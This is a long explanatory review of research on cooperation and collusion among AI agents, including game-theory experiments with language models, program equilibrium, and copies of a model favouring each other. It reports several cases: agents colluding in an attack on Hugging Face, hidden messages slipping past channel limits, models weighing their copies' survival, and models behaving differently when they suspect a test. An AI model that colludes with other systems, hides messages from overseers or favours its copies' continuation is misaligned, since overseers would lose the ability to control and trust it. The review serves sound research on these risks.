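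Kin selection favours relatives, and AI systems are much more like each other than like people. Hendrycks notes that humans are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that people would not want to be treated the way they treat cows. Selection between groups favours whichever group works best, so groups made up only of AI systems could displace mixed groups if people slow the mixed groups down. Selection between groups can also make members kind to each other and vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are towards other troops.

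Hendrycks does not expect moral reasoning to solve the problem either. An AI system might discover moral truths without acting on them, or reach conclusions that are bad for people. For example, a system with the goal of maximising total pleasure might decide that humans take up too much space and energy. He finds institutions more promising, but a powerful AI system that enforced the rules on other systems could itself escape human control.

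In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find Hendrycks's evolutionary argument unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Developers can select models for helpfulness, much as breeders select dogs for tameness, which weakens the prediction that AI systems will become selfish. This argument is a weaker answer to the worry about reciprocity, since a system does not have to evolve to detect that another system responds faster than a person.

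Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* how selection could even favour systems that help people. Systems built on the same technology may fail together, and people may then choose to restore those that have been useful to them. Suppose selfish systems double in number in each normal period, while helpful systems grow by 80% because helping uses resources. In one period out of ten, the systems fail together, and people restore half of the helpful ones but only a tenth of the selfish ones. After ten periods, one selfish system has become about 51 and one helpful system has become about 99.

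Helpful systems lose this advantage if AI systems can repair themselves or each other. If half of the selfish systems also survive the failure, one selfish system becomes 256. Lo and Zhao find that selection stops favouring helpfulness if systems depend too little on people or people cannot tell which systems helped them. On this reasoning, letting AI systems rescue each other could remove one of their reasons to be useful to people.

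### What passes between connected systems

Connections can also spread mistakes and harmful aims without any intention to collude. Suppose each AI system sends its work to ten others, and a false claim or harmful instruction has a 5% chance of taking hold in each of them. Each affected system passes the problem to an average of 0.5 others, so it reaches about two systems on average, including the first, before it dies out. If each system has 30 contacts instead, that average rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the problem can keep spreading until it runs out of new systems to reach.

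Cutting connections between AI systems can stop a fault from spreading even if no individual system becomes more reliable. But it would also slow the spread of corrections, and it would not protect systems that all learned the same error in training.

### The price of separation

Closing a country to trade lowers its income, and separating AI systems could lose benefits too. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) expect deep scientific breakthroughs to come from diverse groups of AI agents working together. They share Drexler's preference for many different systems but want those systems to combine their ideas. The remedy experiment supports both preferences, since the successful groups needed time apart before coming into contact.

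A developer that separates its systems may also fall behind one that does not. In his textbook, Hendrycks describes how some AI companies delayed their chatbots because of safety concerns, while others released theirs and attracted attention and investment. The cautious companies then hurried to catch up. If connected systems work faster, developers could face the same pressure to connect them. Keeping AI systems apart would then be a social dilemma of its own and would require developers to cooperate.

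Even if every developer agreed to keep AI systems apart, the systems might still coordinate. Two agents that set prices for rival shops can do so without exchanging messages, because each can see the other's prices, which can't be hidden without also hiding them from customers. Agents that edit the same files can leave traces for one another, and a permitted message can carry a hidden one, like the remark about clouds that gave away bad news about Microsoft. Lo and Zhao recount that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where agents worked together without being told to.

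### Three degrees of separation

Keeping AI systems apart can mean several things, and the evidence does not support them all equally.

| Degree | What the systems may exchange | What it offers | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total isolation | Nothing, and people combine the results | Faults cannot pass directly between systems, and agreements are hard to reach | The systems cannot build on each other's work, and similar training can still cause similar errors |
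| Limited channels | Specified information at set times | Systems can develop different ideas before combining them | Permitted messages may contain hidden ones |
| Open contact under rules | Anything the rules do not forbid | Most of the gains from working together | Someone has to detect and punish violations |

Total isolation works best for judgements that people can combine without help, such as votes on whether a design is safe. The case for it is strongest when the systems differ and an undetected agreement between them would be disastrous. Experiments with people most support limited channels, at least for hard problems that need several ideas. Open contact makes more sense when the systems must constantly adjust to each other and mistakes are easy to see and reverse.

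One organisation might need to keep some AI systems apart, allow limited communication between them in some cases, and let others communicate freely. A hospital could have several different AI systems diagnose a patient separately, so that their agreement is better evidence that the diagnosis is right. If they disagreed, the hospital could let them exchange their reasons once, with a doctor reading the exchange. The systems that schedule its operating theatres could communicate freely under fixed rules, because they have to coordinate all day and staff would soon notice a double-booked room.

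## Do AI agents respond to repetition, reputation and norms as people do?

The three views disagree partly because they expect different things of AI agents. Cooperation among people depends largely on repetition, reputation and punishment. If AI agents respond to these as people do, companies and governments can create the same conditions and hope for similar results. If agents ignore them, a long relationship or a bad reputation won't restrain them. If agents reciprocate with each other but people don't reciprocate with agents, cooperation could grow among AI systems and leave people out, as Hendrycks fears.

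Researchers have tested this mainly by having language models, the text-trained systems behind most current agents, play games that economists designed for people.

### Meeting again

Early results were discouraging. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2022 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so their findings are now dated. In their ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing. GPT-4 began by cooperating. But if its partner defected in the first round and then cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in all nine. GPT-4 ended with 90 points and the partner with 10. If GPT-4 had gone back to cooperating at once, it would have had 72 and the partner 82.

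Permanent retaliation is common among people too. GPT-4 differed from them more in that it ignored the last round and changes in the continuation probability δ. But it began to forgive when Akata and colleagues mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, a hint that also makes people more forgiving.

GPT-4 was also poor at taking turns. In a second game, players scored only if they chose the same activity. One activity gave the first player 10 points and the second player 7, and the other gave the reverse. People often alternate in this game, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against a partner that alternated, so neither player scored in half the rounds. Yet it could predict its partner's moves correctly from the fifth round, and when it had to state a prediction before choosing, it started taking turns. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against this version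 coordinated with it more often and scored higher in the turn-taking game, but their scores in the prisoner's dilemma hardly changed.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used Axelrod's payoffs but called the two moves L and R. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Then they varied δ from 0.99 to 0.5. Separately, they had the models play each other for ten rounds.

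| Model | Strategy when told only that there are several rounds | Response to a lower δ | Known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Defects only after the partner alone defected | None | Cooperates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Roughly win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperates less at the start and after mutual cooperation | Cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Permanent retaliation | No steady trend | Cooperates |
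| GPT-5 | Between those of Claude and Gemini | Cooperates less after mutual defection and after exploiting the partner | Defects |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Roughly generous tit for tat | Permanent retaliation at every stated δ | Cooperates |

Ignoring δ can be reasonable. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2, so Llama's permanent retaliation makes sense at all four values that Pal and colleagues tried. Claude's rule does not make sense, because a partner can gain by always defecting against it. That partner earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, which at δ = 1/2 comes to about 7.3 points, compared with 6 for cooperating throughout.

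At δ = 1/2, though, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner is certain to cooperate too, and experienced volunteers rarely risk it. Claude and Llama still cooperated in the first round, so they look more like beginners, who also give little weight to δ. Pal and colleagues prompted the models afresh for each decision, so the models had no earlier games to learn from.

In the final round, GPT-5 played more like people, who often cooperate for most of a game with a known end and then stop. The other four models passed up a gain that carried no risk.

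Adding one sentence changed the models' play more than changing δ did. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost every time, while "Think about fair outcomes" made all five models cooperative and forgiving. The first result is odd, because cooperating can earn a player the most points in a repeated game. The models seem to have treated the sentence as a cue to compete. This matters in practice because a company that tells its agent to get the best possible price is giving it much the same instruction.

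### A record that others can see

Agents that never meet twice can still cooperate through reputation. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested this with three models that developers have since replaced. Twelve agents, all running the same model, started with 10 units each. In each of twelve rounds they met in new pairs, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, which received twice that amount.

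The donor could see what share the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the partner in that exchange had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The extra steps help the donor tell whether a recipient who gave little was greedy or was punishing someone greedy. After the last round, the six richest agents went on to the next generation, joined by six new ones that wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations, five times for each model.

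Cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined slightly in all five with GPT-4o. In some groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, it rose for a while and then collapsed. When donors could see only one step back, Claude's gains shrank and Gemini's disappeared.

How generously a group started seems to have mattered. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two unsuccessful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group has to start above some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one. Early experiences matter among people too. Laboratory experiments have found that people are more likely to help those who have helped others, so Claude's groups came closest to the human pattern.

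Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters but ended up with more units on average than they had without the option, perhaps because the possibility of punishment was enough to encourage cooperation. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer. As with Herrmann's students, whether punishment helped depended on how the players used it.

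### Group projects and the effect of reasoning

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave groups of seven agents a common project for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the project multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them equally. The agents first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Rewarding cost one token and gave the recipient one, while punishing cost one and took three from the target. Gürerk and colleagues had run a similar experiment with people in 2006.

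| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | Over 99% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |

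The comparison somewhat favours people, because some of the human figures come from the final rounds, when many people had already moved to the group with sanctions. Llama contributed as much as people did, but it relied almost entirely on rewards, while people relied more on punishment.

The last four rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning tends to undermine cooperation, and the o1-mini results fit that conclusion well. The o3-mini results fit it less well, because contributions rose with reasoning effort. Average earnings still fell, presumably because of punishment, from 43.7 tokens a round at low effort to 37 at high effort. That is less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

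Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models from four developers with and without reasoning. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials of a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

| Model without reasoning / with reasoning | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 |
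| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. In a one-round group project, its cooperation rate fell from 96% with no intermediate steps to 33% with fifteen. They compare this to an earlier finding that people who decide quickly give more than people who deliberate, though researchers still dispute what that finding means.

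Experienced volunteers also seldom cooperate when cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, as in a single round. So o1 behaved much like them, while GPT-4o cooperated far more. Defection in a single round is weak evidence of how an agent treats a partner it will meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes tests that treat each choice in isolation.

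Li and Shirado also ran group projects over ten rounds, telling the models only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o gave less over time and o1 gave more, until fewer than half of all choices were cooperative. Both models adjusted to the behaviour of the other agents, as people do. In these mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but it would have earned even more if everyone had cooperated.

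Results from newer models complicate the idea that reasoning makes models defect. In *CoopEval* (2026), recent models usually defected in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, mostly cooperated when Pal and colleagues told them the game had several rounds. Recent models may therefore distinguish between one round and many, roughly as people learn to, even if some ignore the exact value of δ. The two tests used different instructions, so the comparison is loose.

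### When people know the partner is a machine

Reciprocity between people and AI systems also depends on the people, who may not return an AI system's cooperation. In 2018, before modern language models, Jacob Crandall and colleagues presented a learning algorithm that could cooperate with people about as well as people cooperate with each other. But in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review the evidence and describe a "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. They cite 2021 work by Karpus and colleagues, which found that people were more willing to exploit machines than other people and felt less guilty about it.

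A 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues separated the effects of a partner's behavior from those of people's beliefs about whether it was a bot. Volunteers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and the researchers told some the truth about their partner and lied to others. The bots were better than people at getting volunteers to cooperate, but lost this advantage when volunteers knew they were playing a bot. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that responding to a partner's actions is separate from feeling obliged to reciprocate. An AI system could follow a good cooperative strategy and still be exploited.

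In a large online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decisions.

People's tendency to cooperate less with known bots may disappear in groups. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied 236 people in groups of three people and one simple bot. Half the groups believed the bot was a person. In each of ten rounds, members received 100 tokens and chose how much to put into a project that multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally. Contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whether or not people knew about the bot. Mutzner and colleagues had expected people to give less when they knew, but could rule out an average difference of more than five tokens. People gave more when the rest of the group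 had given more in the previous round.

Participants saw only the group's total, however, so nobody could tell what the bot had done. Bots that gave everything and bots that gave nothing made no significant difference to what people contributed either. The result shows that a label matters little when people can't connect it with anyone's behaviour, but not that they would treat a visible AI partner as an equal. Hiding individual contributions might avoid the machine penalty, but would also keep members from identifying and punishing a free-rider.

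Sanctions can also narrow the gap between how much people cooperate with machines and with each other. Makovi and colleagues found in 2025 that punishment alone raised cooperation with partners presented as machines but didn't close the gap, while punishment and rewards together did. People may also use machines to avoid obligations they would otherwise feel. Yasseri and colleagues describe research in which people found it easier to cheat through an AI agent, because it carried out instructions that a human representative might have refused.

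### What these games can and can't show

Cecilia Tilli doubts that more experiments of this kind will reveal much about advanced agents. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she argues that the games are too simple to predict behaviour in real settings. In more realistic games, it is hard to tell whether an agent failed to cooperate or just failed to understand the task.

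Language models are also sensitive to wording that should make no difference to the game, and their training data probably included discussions of the famous games. Pal and colleagues avoided the usual names for the moves, but a model might still recognise Axelrod's payoffs. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) found that suitably calibrated models can reproduce average human behaviour in such games. That may help researchers simulate people, but it is weaker evidence of how deployed agents will behave, because companies will adjust those agents to suit their own purposes.

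Tilli's third objection is that the models tested so far have not pursued goals very consistently. An agent might cooperate because it hasn't noticed that it could gain by cheating, and its developers could mistake this for good character. The four models that cooperated in a known last round may have missed the chance to gain in this way. Finally, models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and few real tasks look like a prisoner's dilemma.

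She proposes measuring the properties that affect how agents deal with each other, one at a time and in many tasks. Researchers would have to find out how each property changes the outcome and to what extent a given agent has it. For example, an earlier experiment found that agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Her list of properties, which grew out of a 2025 workshop, has five groups.

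| Group | What researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Whose interests the agent serves; whether it helps others at its own expense; whether it wants others to do worse; whether it favours some partners for irrelevant reasons; how much it values later rewards |
| Understanding itself and others | Whether it can predict others' decisions, judge whom to trust and assess its own abilities; what it assumes about strangers |
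| Communication and commitment | Whether it can share or protect private information and make believable promises; whether it keeps them; how well it persuades; whether it coerces or deceives |
| Norms | Whether it expects its reputation to matter; whether it recognises norms and follows them; whether it punishes those who wrong others; whether it helps to set up institutions |
| Strategy | Whether it pursues goals, responds consistently to similar situations and works out rational choices; whether it can find equilibria and improvements that harm nobody; how it chooses allies; how easily others exploit it |

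Tilli does not claim that an agent should have all of these properties. She also separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do. This distinction matters for GPT-4, which could predict its partner in the turn-taking game but did not act on the prediction. A weakness of her approach is that researchers might leave out an important property or define it badly, so she would still use simulated games to check whether agents with certain properties behave as predicted.

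Her objections most weaken claims that a particular model is cooperative or selfish, because one sentence in the prompt can reverse such a result and developers may replace the model within months. The objections apply less to comparisons that change one condition and keep the rest of the wording fixed, such as those that varied δ or the length of the record that donors could see. The results of these comparisons apply only to the models tested, but they are enough to refute the idea that every capable language model will respond to repetition and reputation as people do.

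The evidence for the machine penalty is stronger still. Several teams have found it, and objections about training data or weak goals don't apply because the subjects are human volunteers playing for money. But volunteers who give up a few pence to a bot may behave differently towards an AI system they work with every day.

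## Do copies of one model cooperate for reasons people lack?

Reciprocity and reputation depend on cheaters facing consequences later. People usually do, but an AI agent may not, because its developer can copy it, retrain it under the same name, or fork it (start several agents from the same memory).

Copying can make a good record less reliable. Suppose an honest agent in the running example can expect 50 more deals. If it cheats one customer, it gains 1 at once but loses 1 in each later deal, because its partners defect from then on. Now suppose its owner makes 100 copies for a day, all with the same honest record, and each cheats a different customer before news of the cheating spreads. The owner gains 100 that day and loses only 50 afterwards, compared with trading honestly.

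Forking makes favours harder to repay. If a developer forks an agent after it helps a partner, both resulting agents remember giving the help, and it is unclear which one the partner owes. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, add that repeated dealings may support cooperation less if an agent does not value the reputation of its future continuations.

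Copies of a model can know things about each other that people can't. One program may be able to read another's code before dealing with it, and two copies can each expect the other to reason in much the same way. Both kinds of knowledge could give agents a reason to cooperate even if they will never meet again.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose the two players in the running example submit programs to play for them, and each program can read the other before moving. A program could then cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise.

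If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round with no court to enforce it. The economist Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea program equilibrium in 2004. As in repeated games, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

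The rule is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that an irrelevant change to one copy, such as an added comment, is enough to end cooperation. Two companies that wrote the same rule independently would almost certainly defect against each other.

More tolerant programs look at what the partner will do instead of how its code is written. One type cooperates only if it can prove that the partner will cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that when two of these meet, both find the proof and cooperate if they can search long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

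Another type runs the partner's program to see what it does. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever. One way to prevent this is for each to cooperate outright in, say, 5% of cases and otherwise copy the partner's simulated move. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. A program that always defects against such a partner earns 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.1 on average, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe simulation-based programs as relatively robust.

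None of this transfers easily to language models. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody knows how to prove much about its behaviour from them. A company may also refuse to share its model's weights with a rival. Even if it shares them, the rival still has to know that the model it inspected is the one that will act.

A model could avoid the first problem by writing a short program to play for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote strategies that could read each other's code, and the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. In practice, agents will often have only partial information about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found that programs cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when they had more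 information about each other.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Two copies might cooperate without reading anything. If a copy is likely to make the same choice as its partner, its own decision is evidence of what the partner will do.

Let m be the chance that the partner makes the same choice as the player, whichever choice that is. A player who cooperates gets 2 if the partner matches and 0 if not, which averages 2m. A player who defects gets 1 if the partner matches and 3 if not, which averages m + 3(1−m) = 3 − 2m. On this reasoning, the player should cooperate when

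2m > 3 − 2m, that is, when m > 75%.

At 90%, for example, cooperating brings 1.8 on average and defecting brings 1.2.

This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause. The partner decides separately, so cooperating does not cause the partner to cooperate. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does, so an agent following causal decision theory defects however high m is.

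Defenders of the evidential view can point out that two copies that follow it earn 2 each, while two copies that follow causal decision theory earn 1 each. Defenders of causal decision theory can answer that either of the first two copies would have earned 3 by defecting alone. But exact copies in identical situations may not be able to choose differently, just as two calculators of the same model show the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. On a third view, functional decision theory, each copy should therefore choose the answer that is best for their shared calculation to give, which for exact copies is to cooperate.

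Philosophers have not settled the dispute. It has mattered little in practice for people, who rarely know that someone else reasons almost exactly as they do. AI agents may often know this about another agent, because many of them run on the same few models.

### How models respond to likeness

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models reason like this. They gave nine models the payoffs above for a single round and told them to maximise their own points. They also told each model how similarly it and its partner reach decisions, as a score from 0% to 100%. Each model answered ten times at each score.

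When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70%, at a score of 80%, but it never cooperated at a score of 100%. In one answer at 100%, it reasoned that both players would see that defection dominates, so both would defect.

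Kundu and colleagues treat the score as the chance that the partner copies the player's choice, and assume the partner otherwise chooses independently. Cooperating is then the player's better choice when the score is above 50%, the same condition as before. An independent partner matches the player half the time, averaged over the player's two choices, so a score of 50% means a 75% chance of a match.

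The 50% threshold also equals the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner, 1/2. So in this game similarity can replace relatedness, r, in Nowak's rule for kin selection, but only for an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit to 5 and then 10, the threshold fell to 20% and then 10%. Three of the five models they retested then cooperated almost every time once the similarity score reached a level between 10% and 30%.

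The models were less sensitive to where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told them it was based either on tests, ranging from difficult exam questions to personality quizzes, or on dice rolls and coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to meaningful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly discounted random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score was 100%. GPT-5.4 mini ignored every score.

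For two of the four models that responded, an arbitrary number worked almost as well as a relevant one. People can make a similar mistake, since they tend to be more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday. A dishonest agent could exploit this mistake by claiming to be 90% similar to its partner and then defecting, which would give it a payoff of 3 and its partner 0.

Letting models judge similarity for themselves doesn't solve the problem. When they read each other's answers and explanations, they rated one another as highly similar even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. They then earned an average of 1.62 points in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.02 when their similarity score was based on how often their exam answers agreed. Overestimating their similarity helped them because both sides did it, but it would not have helped against a partner that only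 sounded similar.

A record of behaviour may be harder to fake than a score. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents that planned ahead consistently settled into stable cooperation by inferring that their partners behaved like them. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. If that trend continues, this kind of cooperation may become more common.

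### Concern, shared goals or a return

An agent may help a copy without reasoning about their similarity. It may care about the copy, expect the copy to pursue the same goals, or hope for something in return. These motives can look the same from outside. For instance, observers could not tell why agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave up their own chances of success to help others.

An agent's reason for cooperating affects what it would do in other situations. An agent that cares about its copy should keep helping even when their interests conflict, while one that helps because they share goals should stop. One that hopes for something in return may stop when nobody will find out.

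Perrault and Wilder designed an experiment to separate these motives. They told each model that it was running on a platform where each instance earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for computing. An instance whose balance falls below zero shuts down for good. They also told the model that credits were worth about a dollar each and that instances could later spend them on whatever goals they preferred.

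Each model faced four kinds of choice:

- It could take some credits for itself or let another instance earn 40. Varying the first amount showed how much it valued the other's credits.
- With 9 credits left, it could earn the 1 credit it needed to survive, or shut down so that the other instance could earn 10,000.
- It could earn 100 credits or let the other instance earn the 1 credit that it needed to survive.
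- It could take on work it liked less so that the other instance got work it would probably prefer. Both still earned the same number of credits.

The prompt described the other instance in one of seven ways. Two descriptions, "your own continuation" and "a fork of you", were both explained as meaning that it had the same weights and the same memory, including the current choice. A third described another copy of the model with a different history. The other four described a different model: one with similar goals, one with similar abilities, one that had mostly spent its spare resources on video games, and one given no further details.

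Perrault and Wilder also varied the setting. In the baseline, the other instance would never learn about the choice. In the second setting, future partners could see every choice. In the third, the model learned that it was in a repeated evaluation that would score it on its average credits over many runs. The table summarises the results.

| Model | Baseline | Public choices | Repeated evaluation |
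|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | Valued credits for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as much as its own, but often accepted shutdown only for its continuation | Gave more credits and preferred work, but was no readier to shut down | Became much less cooperative, though it still gave preferred work to its continuation |
| GLM 5.3 | Broadly similar, with some reluctance to let any partner shut down | Gave more to partners less like itself | Became less cooperative with every partner |
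| Claude Fable 5.1 | Valued nearly every partner's credits as much as its own and accepted shutdown to keep partners running | Changed little | Valued credits for its continuation or fork more than credits for others |

Making choices public changes what a model can expect in return, but not who its partner is. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 became more generous when their choices were public, so the prospect of a return seems to be part of why they cooperate. Fable's behaviour hardly changed, which suggests it was not cooperating for a return.

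The prompt describes a continuation and a fork in the same way, so both are equally useful to a model. Yet GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted shutdown to benefit a continuation and almost never did so for a fork. Perrault and Wilder think this shows that the model's concern for another instance depends on how close that instance seems. But "continuation" may suggest the only future the instance will have, while "fork" suggests a separate one. In that case, accepting shutdown for a continuation would be closer to self-interest.

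Giving up preferred work is better evidence of concern than giving up credits, because the partner has little use for the work later. Fable nearly always gave up preferred work in the baseline, while GPT Sol 5.6 did so about half the time for its continuation and less often for others.

Shared goals are the hardest motive to isolate. GPT Sol 5.6 may have valued credits for a model with similar goals because those credits would serve its own goals, or because it cared more about models like itself. Fable was more willing to let the video-game player shut down than it was with other partners, perhaps because it thought the credits would be wasted or because it cared less about that partner. Perrault and Wilder accept that when a description could affect both usefulness and concern, a change in behaviour can't show which one caused it.

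The repeated evaluation should have encouraged models to cooperate with their copies. Suppose each copy of a model is the one that shuts down half the time and the one that earns 10,000 credits the other half. If all copies accept shutdown for each other, they average about 5,000 credits per choice, far more than if each protects itself. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 instead became more focused on their own immediate credits. Only Fable favoured its copies as this reasoning suggests, and it also became more willing to let a copy shut down in return for credits.

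These results may not tell us much about agents in real jobs. Perrault and Wilder say that current models don't have very stable dispositions of this kind and that changing the role a prompt suggests can greatly change their behaviour. The models may also have been responding to what they thought the testers wanted. In 19% of sampled baseline answers, GLM 5.3 mentioned that the situation might be a test or simulation, compared with 4% for Fable. GPT Sol 5.6 almost never mentioned this, but that doesn't show it was unaware. The published summaries of its reasoning often gave no sign of why its choices changed.

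### The cost of acting alike

Similar agents are likely to make the same choice, but not necessarily a good one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could talk to each other. The agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Acting alike is also a problem when agents need to do different things. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

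Two people who meet in a doorway usually get past each other because one moves a little sooner, but identical agents might keep stepping aside at the same moment. Giving each agent a different number or role, or letting chance decide who goes first, would help. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on procedures, though it says success would depend on their instructions and motives and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

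The most wasteful example involved a queue for limited computing capacity. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that asked for access up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. An agent that expected the others to copy its behaviour would have had good reason to send fewer requests, but these agents behaved alike without taking that into account.

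Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation. Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may all make the same mistake.

Agents can also become more alike by watching each other. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) describes an experiment in which large groups of agents settled on one of two meaningless options. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia released the research in 2024 as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. *Science Advances* published it in 2026 under a slightly different title, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

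Each agent began with one of the two options at random. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing, and nobody told them to follow the majority. For nearly every model tested, the chance that an agent picked the first option followed the formula

½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is now the first option's share of the group minus the second's, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If 60% of a group favours the first option, m is 0.2, and the next agent picks that option with the following probability.

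| Majority force β | Chance of choosing the option that 60% favour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |

When β is below 1, a majority tends to shrink. When β is above 1, a small majority tends to grow, but complete agreement requires a higher β. Even in a unanimous group, each agent breaks away with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). For agreement to last, this probability has to be below roughly 1/N, where N is the group size. That requires a β of about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

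For most models, β fell as groups grew, which limited how many agents could agree. The limit was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested. Among the models tested, the more capable ones generally reached agreement in larger groups, so the newer models that have since replaced them may agree in even larger groups.

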